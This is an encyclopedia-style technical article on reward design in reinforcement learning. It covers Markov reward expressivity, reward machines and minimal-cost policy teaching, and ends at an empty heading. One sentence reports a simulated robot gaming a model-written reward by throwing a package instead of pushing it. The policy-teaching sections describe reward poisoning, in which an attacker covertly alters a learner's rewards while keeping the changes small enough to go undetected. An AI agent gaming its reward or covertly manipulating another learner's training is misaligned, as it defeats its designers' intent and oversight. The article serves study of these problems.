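# Reward design: changing an agent's reward function to influence what it learns and does

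## What reward design is and what it can aim at

Reward design is the study of how to choose or change a learning agent's reward function so that the agent learns to behave as a designer wants. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total, so whoever sets the numbers can influence its behaviour without programming each step. The agent is usually a computer program, such as the controller of a simulated robot, but some of the theory applies equally to a pupil who works for gold stars or a customer who responds to discounts.

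### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking actions. For each state, it gives either one action or a probability for each action. The model assumes the agent can observe the full state of its environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a simplification of the general case, where the agent sees only part of the state.

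The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over time:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later, and when γ is below 1 it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moves around a grid and receives +10 for reaching the goal square and −1 for a step to any other square. With γ = 0.9, a three-step route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, and a five-step route has a return of about 3.1. An agent that maximises its return therefore takes the shorter route, although the reward function contains nothing about distance.

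The Q-value, or action value, Q(s, a) measures how good an action is in the long run. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value, given that the agent also acts optimally afterwards.

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate these values from experience. In Q-learning, the algorithm that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave their simulated agents, the agent starts with rough guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

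new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′]

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest current estimate, but occasionally takes a random one in case an estimate is wrong. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the true values and the agent's policy converges to an optimal one, whatever the rewards are.

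Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is the idea behind reward design, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues examine it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

### The true objective, the original reward and the designed reward

Discussions of reward design often fail to distinguish between the true objective, which is what the designer cares about, the original reward, which the task or agent had to begin with, and the designed reward, which the agent ends up learning from. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot experiment that includes all three. The true objective was for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The original reward was a hand-written function that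 came with the simulator. The designed rewards were new functions that language models wrote and the robot trained on. One came from Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing training statistics. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead of pushing it gently.

Terms vary between papers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing reward functions, uses "task objective", "reference reward" and "candidate reward" for roughly these three things. It adds the benchmark score, which is only a measurement of the true objective. If the task is to lift a cube and hold it up for two seconds, and the robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the score is 0.8, even if its arm jerks about during the hold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also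 represents the designer's preferences as a reward function, which the designer cannot specify exactly, and the agent optimises a proxy for it.

It also matters whether the original reward belongs to the agent or to the task. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), it belongs to the agent, which has its own preferences. A teacher with different interests wants to change which policy is best for the agent, but can only add incentives to the agent's existing reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), the original reward belongs to the task and is treated as correct, so a designed reward that led to a different best policy would be a mistake.

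### The general problem

Suppose that a designer may choose any reward function R from an allowed set 𝓡. The agent trains on R in an environment M by means of a learning algorithm L, and the outcome is a policy, L(M, R). The designer has some measure F of how good a policy is. The reward design problem is to find

the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[ F( L(M, R) ) ],

where E stands for the expected value, since training involves chance. Lee and colleagues define the problem in nearly this form, except that their measure scores how well the policy's behaviour matches an instruction, such as a sentence or a video. Singh and colleagues, from whom the formulation descends, applied their measure to the agent's whole history of learning and acting, averaged over a range of environments. Under their version, blunders that the agent makes while it is still learning count against the reward function. Under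 the version of Lee and colleagues only the finished policy counts.

In the formula, reward functions are things to search through and test. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) identifies this view as the lasting change of perspective that Singh and colleagues brought about. Testing takes a lot of compute because F applies only after training. Five rounds of search with ten candidate rewards each, at a million training steps per candidate, take 50 million steps.

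Devidze's general algorithm designs rewards over several rounds. The learner starts with a policy π₀. In round k, the designer picks a reward Rₖ from the allowed set that does best by some criterion, given the original reward, a target policy and the learner's current policy πₖ₋₁. The learner then trains on Rₖ with algorithm L to get πₖ. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the learner's latest policy. The criterion can judge a reward function directly, for instance by how much guidance it gives a learner at this stage, so the designer doesn't have to train a policy for every candidate.

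Devidze asks for three properties in a designed reward. Any policy that is optimal under it should also be optimal under the original reward (invariance), people should be able to understand it (interpretability), and it should speed up learning (informativeness). A reward given only when the agent completes the task is invariant and interpretable but usually not informative, since an untrained agent may go a very long time without receiving any reward.

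### What a designer may want

Invariance is a sensible requirement only for some purposes. The literature contains at least these aims:

- One target policy: the agent should do exactly what the designer has specified.
- A set of allowed policies: the agent may do anything that avoids certain forbidden actions, an aim that Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, call admissible policy teaching.
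- The principal's own gain: a designer who pays the agent wants whatever behaviour is worth most to the designer, within a budget.
- Faster learning: the best policy should stay the same and the agent should reach it sooner.
- Help for a limited agent: an agent with poor memory or little time to learn may serve the designer better if it pursues something other than the designer's goal.
- Properties such as honesty or accepting shutdown: the designer wants a disposition that holds in situations nobody has listed.

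The choice of aim changes how hard the problem is. When the designer knows the agent's own rewards and has one target policy in mind, it can find suitable incentives with a linear program, a standard and fast type of calculation. Zhang and Parkes proved that the corresponding problem of maximising the designer's own gain is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. In that problem, the designer has to find both the behaviour to encourage and the incentives for it at the same time.

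### An example with three actions

Suppose an environment has a single state and three actions, a, b and c, with original rewards of 10, 6 and 3. Every action leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the return is 100 for always choosing a, 60 for always choosing b and 30 for always choosing c. The Q-values under the optimal policy are closer together, at 100, 96 and 93, because they measure the return from taking an action once and then always choosing a. These Q-values differ by the same amounts as the immediate rewards, so a designer can work with the immediate rewards alone.

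Under the original reward, a competent agent chooses a. Suppose the designer wants it to choose c, and wants the reward for c to exceed the reward for any other action by at least 1, so that an agent that settles for nearly the best action still picks c. If changes carry no penalty, the designer can raise the reward for c to 11, or to 1,000. Many designed rewards meet the requirement, and the problem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

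The choice between designs depends on how much they change the reward. Banihashem and colleagues measure this as the Euclidean distance between the original and the designed reward, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The gap between a and c is 7, and with the margin the designer has to shift the two rewards by 8 relative to each other. Raising c by 8 gives a distance of 8, while lowering a by 4 and raising c by 4 gives √32, or about 5.7. A designer who only wants to keep the agent away from a can make an even smaller change by promoting b, which starts closer to the top.

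| The designer wants | Permitted changes | Cheapest rewards for a, b, c | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | increases only | 10, 6, 11 | 8 |
| c | increases and cuts | 6, 6, 7 | 5.7 |
| anything except a | increases only | 10, 11, 3 | 5 |
| anything except a | increases and cuts | 7.5, 8.5, 3 | 3.5 |

The agent can still take an action worth 6 under the original reward if the designer only rules out action a, but it gets only 3 if the designer requires action c. If the original reward measures something the designer values, this is a second reason to require no more than necessary.

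When rewards are real payments, the designer's budget limits which actions the designer can induce. Zhang and Parkes allow no punishments and limit the discounted total of all payments. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 8 at every step for choosing c adds up to 80, and a bonus of 5 for choosing b adds up to 50, so a principal with a budget of 60 can induce b but not c. Their formal model also attaches payments to states. In an environment with one state, such a payment raises the value of all three actions equally and doesn't change the agent's choice, so the principal would need to be allowed to pay for actions. Whether a solution exists can therefore depend on which reward functions are allowed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no solution even when every reward function that depends only on the agent's latest experience is allowed.

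All of these figures are for a learner that finds the best action. A Q-learner may not find it if it starts with every estimate at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. Under the rewards 6, 6 and 7, its first action gets a positive estimate while the other two stay at zero, so the learner repeats that action for ever. It ends up on c one time in three. Subtracting 8 from every reward gives −2, −2 and −1, which leaves the ranking of the actions and the optimal policy unchanged. But the estimate for each action the learner tries now falls below those of the untried ones, so it tries all three and settles on c.

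Singh and colleagues saw something like this in their experiments. Reward functions that gave a positive number for success and zero for everything else did very badly, and they tentatively suggested that, without negative rewards, their agents did not do this kind of exploration. A reward calculated to be right for an ideal learner can therefore work badly for a real one.

### Origins

Adjusting rewards to train machines took hold in robotics in the 1990s under the name shaping, a term from animal training. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to teach simulated and real robots predefined behaviours, and got their best results when the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, studied the use of rewards to speed up learning.

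Zhang and Parkes introduced policy teaching in 2008, approaching it from economics, which has long studied how a firm can motivate an employee. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) addressed the narrower aim of inducing one policy chosen in advance. Also in 2009, Singh and colleagues posed what later authors call the optimal reward problem. They were asking why animals would have drives such as curiosity when natural selection acts only on reproductive success.

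In December 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain's reward system, published *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He complained that reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and hundreds of pages to how to maximise it. Researchers had by then been writing about reward design for some three decades, but most of that work takes the designer's measure of success as given. Byrnes was asking for a reward function that would make a very capable agent care about human welfare for its own sake.

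## Which goals a reward function can express

Most reward functions are Markov, which means that the reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues asked which tasks such functions can convey. In their set-up, a designer called Alice has a task in mind, and an agent called Bob learns only from the rewards she gives him.

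### Three kinds of task

Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies divides all deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in a given state) into good and bad ones.
- An ordering of policies ranks them in as many grades as Alice likes, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. It can convey tasks such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps.

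A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if, from the start state, every acceptable policy has the highest possible expected return and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Both versions require more than Bob ending up with some policy from the set, because Alice must make all of the acceptable policies good. For the two orderings, the returns must follow the order Alice chose.

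Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. Alice can give a reward of 1 for the prescribed action in each state and 0 for anything else. The difficulties start when she has preferences among several policies. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three forms, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works. If the environment has only one state, though, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

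### A task that no Markov reward expresses

A reward function can fail to express a goal even when there are only two states, left and right, and two actions, a and b. Suppose that either action takes the agent to the other state. Alice wants the agent to choose different actions in the two states, so of the four deterministic policies, she accepts "a on the left, b on the right" and "b on the left, a on the right".

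Suppose both of these policies are optimal from every state. On the left, the first policy uses a and the second uses b, so both actions are optimal there. By the same reasoning, both actions are optimal on the right. But any policy that picks an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so "always a" and "always b", which Alice wanted to exclude, are optimal too.

Letting the acceptable policies have unequal returns doesn't help. Write x(a) and x(b) for the rewards on the left, and y(a) and y(b) for those on the right. If the agent starts on the left, its return is the last column of this table multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²):

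| Action on the left | Action on the right | Acceptable | Discounted reward from the first two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | yes | x(a) + γ y(b) |
| b | a | yes | x(b) + γ y(a) |
| a | a | no | x(a) + γ y(a) |
| b | b | no | x(b) + γ y(b) |

Whatever the rewards are, the two acceptable rows add up to the same total as the two unacceptable rows, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones.

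For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid. The reward for a step north can't depend on whether the previous step was north. A more artificial counterexample is a pair of policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They have the same return, so Alice can't make one better than the other.

### Finding a reward or showing that there is none

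Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate the expected number of visits to each state (or each state and action, if rewards depend on both), discounting later visits. The policy's return is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
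2. Do the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every fringe policy to fall short of them by at least ε.
4. Use a linear program to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

The fringe keeps the calculation small. A 4 × 3 grid with one wall, two squares that end the episode, and four possible moves in each of the other nine squares has 262,144 deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 27 neighbours to check. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for all three kinds of task if rewards can be any real numbers. A variant that restricts rewards to a finite set of values is NP-hard.

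Alice also has to know the environment. The method extends to a finite list of environments, but there may be no single reward function that expresses a task in all of them, even if the task can be expressed in each one separately.

Abel and colleagues tested how common failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting produced some inexpressible sets, and the share of expressible ones fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. In a separate test on the 4 × 3 grid, where moves slip 35% of the time, they designed a reward for two very cautious policies. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire square steps sideways and waits for a random slip to carry it past. A Q-learner trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. The usual reward,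 +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, favoured slightly different behaviour.

### When maximising reward loses nothing

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions Alice's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them exactly. They start from her preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries (probability distributions over histories). One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always produces the better lottery.

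Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: Alice can compare any two lotteries, though she may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
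- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u ranks lotteries by expected utility. This utility belongs to whole histories, however, and a Markov reward has to break it up into steps. The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, makes that possible. Let t·A be the lottery A with one extra step t placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

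u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A), where r(t) = u(t).

This is the discounted return, written one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward of this form represents them. They let the discount factor vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than the fixed γ used in most reinforcement learning.

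The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom because the first step reverses Alice's preference between the same two continuations. After a on the left, she prefers b on the right, but after b on the left, she prefers a on the right. The example with the unreachable state falls outside the theory because its two policies produce identical histories, so there are no differing histories to rank.

Objectives with a constraint can violate Independence. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. The fast route earns 10 but exceeds the budget by 1 unit, the slow route earns 5 and uses exactly the budget, and waiting earns 0 and leaves 1 unit unused. The designer prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the constraint. But a coin toss between the fast route and waiting earns 5 on average and meets the budget, while a toss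 between the slow route and waiting earns only 2.5. Mixing each route with waiting therefore reverses the designer's preference.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask whether such cases reveal a problem with the axioms or with the objectives. An average energy budget is an ordinary thing to want, so an objective can break an axiom without being confused, but the designer then needs something other than a single Markov reward.

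The scope of an axiom is also open to dispute. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, so the agent strictly prefers tossing a coin between two equally good actions to picking either. This preference violates the Independence axiom as usually stated. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to randomness from the environment, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

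### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including those that choose actions at random. They argue that agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so a reward that is right only about the best policy may steer training towards a bad one. They studied three types of task.

When several objectives each have their own reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, this excludes maximising the worst-scoring objective, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and putting one objective strictly before another. Strict priority conflicts with Continuity because it leaves no break-even point between objectives, as when no saving of time can justify any added risk of an accident.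 *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops alternative axioms for problems with such priorities.

Risk aversion is also hard to express with a reward function. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed payoff of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution by applying a curved function to the total payoff. Skalse and Abate proved that, when γ is at least 0.5, changing the Markov reward cannot transform the return in this way across all possible trajectories. If the new reward ranks all trajectories in the same order as the old one, the two returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Some environments allow exceptions, but the designer has to know the environment in detail to use them.

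Bowling and colleagues explain why with an example. An agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. If the score is the mean minus three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, but the second requires the agent to remember the first reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes a running record of past reward, which supplies this memory.

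Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to return. An ordinary reward can express this in any one environment, for example by penalising every state from which the agent can't get back. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward expresses a genuinely modal task in all environments. The designer would have to identify the states with no way back in each new environment, and reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody knows them in advance.

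Their remedy for all three types is to change the learning algorithm. For example, an agent can estimate its return on each of several rewards separately and then improve a smooth function of those estimates. The designer therefore needs a specialised algorithm instead of an off-the-shelf one.

### Rewards with memory

Another remedy is to let the reward depend on history. If Alice's preferences satisfy the first four axioms, she can always set the reward for each step to the change in utility it brings, r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h), where h is everything that has happened so far. In general, this requires a complete record of the past. With ten possible combinations of observation and action per step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, too many for the agent to learn about each one separately.

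A reward machine keeps a small summary of what has happened so far. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. A labelling function detects relevant events as they occur, and these events determine how the machine changes state.

In the main example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up coffee. If the agent reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The reward for entering the office is 1 if the agent has picked up coffee and 0 otherwise, so the reward is Markov in the pair of location and machine state but not in location alone. Ordinary Q-learning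 works on those pairs.

A machine with three states also solves the two-state task. Its state records whether the agent last took a, last took b or has not yet acted, and the machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from the last. At γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies have a return of 9, and "always a" and "always b" have a return of 0.

This memory increases the number of situations the agent must learn about to the number of environment states multiplied by the number of machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues offset this by reusing experience. After each real step, their method calculates what the reward and next machine state would have been from every machine state, and learns from all of these cases. An agent that enters the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there once it has some. With tabular Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal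 policy. A second method, which learns each stage as a separate subtask, can be quick but may produce a suboptimal policy, because the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip shorter.

Using a reward machine also requires writing it and detecting its events. *RM-VLM* (2026) generates reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and grounds them in visual input.

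An ordinary reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit or base rewards on how many times the agent has visited a place. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory that can grow, so the machine could check that an agent has put back as many boxes as it took. The policy may then have to depend on the whole stack, but restricting it to the top few entries keeps it more compact. Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy ones.

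Linear temporal logic can express some objectives that reward machines can't, such as "eventually reach the door". A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the door at each step will almost surely get there, while one with no chance never will. The policy's score, which is its probability of satisfying the formula, therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the chance per step rises above zero. Subramani and colleagues show that reward machines can't produce such jumps, because their discounted returns change gradually with the policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) accordingly ranks reward machines below temporal logic in expressive power. But that ranking holds only for pass-or-fail conditions. In an environment without chance, numerical rewards can put three deterministic policies in strict order, but a formula can't, because it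 is either true or false of each trajectory.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives, pair by pair, and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They did not measure how hard each is to optimise. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as a language whose meaning lies in the preferences it conveys, and they list ease of computation separately from expressive power. Markov rewards are well suited to computation because they work with dynamic programming, which calculates long-run values one step at a time and underlies many standard algorithms for planning and learning.

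## Inducing one policy, or only ruling out bad actions

Many rewards can make a given deterministic policy the best one, so most research on inducing a policy looks for the reward that differs least from the original. A smaller change costs less if the designer has to pay for it, and it does less damage if the original reward describes a task the designer values.

Researchers have studied this problem as both policy teaching and reward poisoning. In policy teaching, a teacher or firm adds incentives to an agent's own rewards so that the agent adopts a chosen policy. In reward poisoning, an attacker tampers with a learner's rewards for the same purpose, keeping the changes small to avoid detection. The optimisation problem is the same in both cases, so results about attackers also apply to well-meaning designers.

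### The smallest change that makes one policy best

Write R₀ for the original reward, R for the designed reward and π† for the target policy. The designer has to

choose R to minimise ‖R − R₀‖,

such that score(π†, R) ≥ score(π, R) + ε for every other policy π.

Here ‖R − R₀‖ is the size of the change, usually the Euclidean distance. The score of a policy is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step. The margin ε is a positive number that prevents ties, in which the agent could settle on a policy other than the target. It also ensures that a smallest sufficient change exists. If the target only had to score strictly higher than the other policies, the designer could always make any working change slightly smaller.

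As stated, the problem has one constraint for every rival policy. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved that the designer only needs to check the target policy's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. These are similar to the "fringe" in Abel and colleagues' algorithm.

To show that the target policy beats every other policy by at least ε, it is enough to check its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in only one state. Suppose the target beats every neighbour by at least ε, and take a policy that differs from it in several states. In at least one of those states, switching to the target's action doesn't lower the policy's score. Repeating such switches eventually leaves a neighbour of the target. That neighbour scores at least as high as the original policy, so the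 target beats the original policy by at least ε too.

When the transition probabilities are fixed, each policy's return is linear in the rewards, so every constraint is linear too. The rewards that satisfy the constraints form a convex region, so the average of any two suitable rewards is also suitable. Standard methods can efficiently find the lowest-cost rewards in this region. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, measure cost as the expected total of the payments when the agent follows the target policy. This cost is also linear in the rewards, so their problem is a linear program. Rakhsha and colleagues also let the designer alter the transition probabilities, and the joint problem is no longer convex in general.

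Zhang and Parkes attach payments to states, and such payments can't induce every target policy, even when there are several states. For example, if an agent in either of two states can stay or move to the other, no payments on states can make it strictly prefer to stay whichever state it is in.

Rewards for actions remove this obstacle. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, proved that such rewards can give any target policy whatever margin the designer wants. They first set the Q-values, ε for the target action in each state and 0 for the others, then solve for the rewards that produce them, which are (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for any other. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the target action earns 0.1 and every other action earns −0.9. An agent that always follows the target has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If it deviates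 once and then returns to the target, it gets −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. The gap is 1, equal to ε, whatever the transition probabilities are.

That recipe doesn't use the original reward, so it may change the reward more than necessary. To minimize the change, Ma and colleagues solve the convex program, with a margin of ε between Q-values in every state. Their smallest example again has two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, and the designer wants the agent to move every time. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the smallest change swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the change has a Euclidean norm of √4 = 2.

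A designer can estimate the cost before solving the program. Let Δ be the largest shortfall in any state between the Q-value of the target action and that of the best alternative, plus ε. If the agent learns from one recorded example of each state and action, and there are n such pairs, the cost lies between

½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ√n.

In the two-state example, the original Q-values are 10 for staying and 9 for moving, so Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The bounds on the cost are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true cost is 2. The bounds are far apart, but both grow in proportion to Δ, so inducing a target policy that is already nearly optimal has a low cost.

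Ma and colleagues also tested larger problems. In one grid world, the designer wanted the agent to take a different route to its goal. The smallest change that achieved this had a Euclidean norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In another, the agent originally went to a nearby goal worth 1 and ignored a distant one worth 2. A change with a norm of 0.38 sent it to the distant goal, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. The largest changes tended to be near the start, because discounting shrinks the effect of changes to later rewards.

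Another experiment used a simulated vehicle whose controller learned from 400 recorded steps. Changing the rewards by 0.73 in total, compared with their original size of 112.94, redirected the vehicle to a new destination. The controller always fits a quadratic loss function and derives a linear steering rule from it, so the designer can only target a rule that some quadratic loss would produce.

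### When the agent is still learning

In these calculations, the designer edits the reward function once, before the agent plans. Rakhsha and colleagues also studied an agent that learns step by step while the designer alters its rewards as they arrive. The alterations are then added up over time, and a different design can give the smallest total.

In the earlier example with three actions, whose original rewards are 10, 6 and 3, the smallest one-off edit that induces c changes them to 6, 6 and 7. But once the agent has settled on c, the designer has to add 4 to the reward at every step, indefinitely. The designer could instead leave the reward for c at 3 and cut both others to 2. This is a larger one-off edit, √(8² + 4²) = 8.9 instead of 5.7, but the designer then intervenes only when the agent tries a or b, which a competent learner does less and less often.

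Rakhsha and colleagues make this precise with regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the learner earned. In the three-action example, each step on a wrong action loses at least ε of designed reward, so the number of wrong steps is at most the regret divided by ε. In larger environments the bound has the same form with some extra terms. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, as it does for many learning algorithms, the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target goes to zero, and so does the designer's average cost per step.

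### Ruling out actions instead

A designer often has no particular policy in mind and only wants to keep the agent from doing certain things. Zhang and colleagues had already extended their linear program to partial target policies, which leave some of the agent's behaviour open. Banihashem and colleagues went further with admissible policy teaching, in which the designer lists the allowed actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only allowed actions in every state the agent can reach by following it, regardless of what it would do in other states.

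The designer has two other concerns. It wants to change the reward as little as possible, and it wants the agent to do well under the original reward, which still describes the task. Banihashem and colleagues combine these into one quantity,

‖R − R₀‖ − λ × score(π, R₀),

where π is the policy the agent adopts and λ is the weight on performance. Lower values are better. The score uses the original reward, although the agent chooses its policy by looking only at the designed one.

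Banihashem and colleagues assume the designer knows only that the agent will adopt a deterministic policy whose score under the designed reward is within ε of the best. All such policies must be admissible, and the designer plans for the one that does worst under the original reward. Suppose the designed rewards for a, b and c were 7, 8.5 and 8, ε were 1, and a were the only one forbidden. The agent might choose b or c, and the designer would have to assume c, which is worth only 3 under the original reward. The full problem is to find the designed reward whose worst-case policy scores highest under the original reward.

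### Why more freedom makes the problem harder

Allowing more policies may lower the minimum cost and cannot raise it, since the designer could still force any one of them. But the minimum is much harder to find, because the suitable reward functions no longer form a convex set.

The three-action example shows how the set of suitable rewards can fail to be convex. Suppose that only a is forbidden. Rewards of 10, 11 and 3 for a, b and c are suitable because the agent chooses b, and rewards of 10, 6 and 11 are suitable because it chooses c. Their average is 10, 8.5 and 7, under which the agent chooses a. The suitable rewards form one region where the agent chooses b and another where it chooses c, and the designer has to search both.

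With one state, there are only two regions. With 20 states and two allowed actions in each, there can be about a million admissible policies, each with its own region. Checking only neighbours reduces the number of policies that a given target must outperform, but it doesn't help the designer decide which policy should be the target.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. Finding the lowest-cost design is NP-hard even if the designer ignores performance (λ = 0). Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a cost within a factor of √(n^(1−p)) of the minimum, for any p between 0 and 1, where n is the number of state-action pairs. For small p this factor is almost √n, which is 100 for a problem with 1,000 states and ten actions. The proof uses exact cover by 3-sets, a classic problem that asks whether some of the sets in a collection of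 three-element sets cover every element exactly once.

This result covers the worst case, so many particular problems may still be easy. It also means that the single-policy problem is the exception. Maximising the designer's own gain, which Zhang and Parkes studied, is hard for a similar reason.

### A simpler problem that comes close

Banihashem and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a surrogate. The designer picks one admissible policy π, together with a reward that forces it, so that every near-optimal policy agrees with π in all the states that π visits. It then looks for the pair with the lowest value of

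‖R − R₀‖ − λ × score(π, R₀).

For any fixed π, this is essentially the single-policy problem, which a convex program can solve approximately. The surrogate still requires a search over policies and is also NP-hard, but searching through policies is easier than searching through reward functions.

Any solution to the surrogate rules out all the inadmissible policies. Its cost may be higher than necessary, because it makes one admissible policy beat the others even if the designer would accept any of them. Suppose the original rewards were 3 for a, 6 for b and 6 for c, with only a forbidden, ε = 1 and λ = 0. The agent already avoids a, so the true problem has a cost of zero. The surrogate still has to separate b from c, for instance by moving their rewards to 6.5 and 5.5, at a cost of 0.71.

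The excess over the true optimum is at most

(ε/μ_min) × √n,

where n is again the number of state-action pairs and μ_min is the lowest positive frequency with which any policy visits any state, counting later visits at a discount. In the example this gives 1 × √3, or 1.73. In larger environments the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. If some policy reaches a state just once, after 20 steps, then at γ = 0.9 the frequency for that state is 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.012. With 40 state-action pairs and a margin of only 0.1, the bound on the excess is then at least 52.

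### The three-action example, worked out

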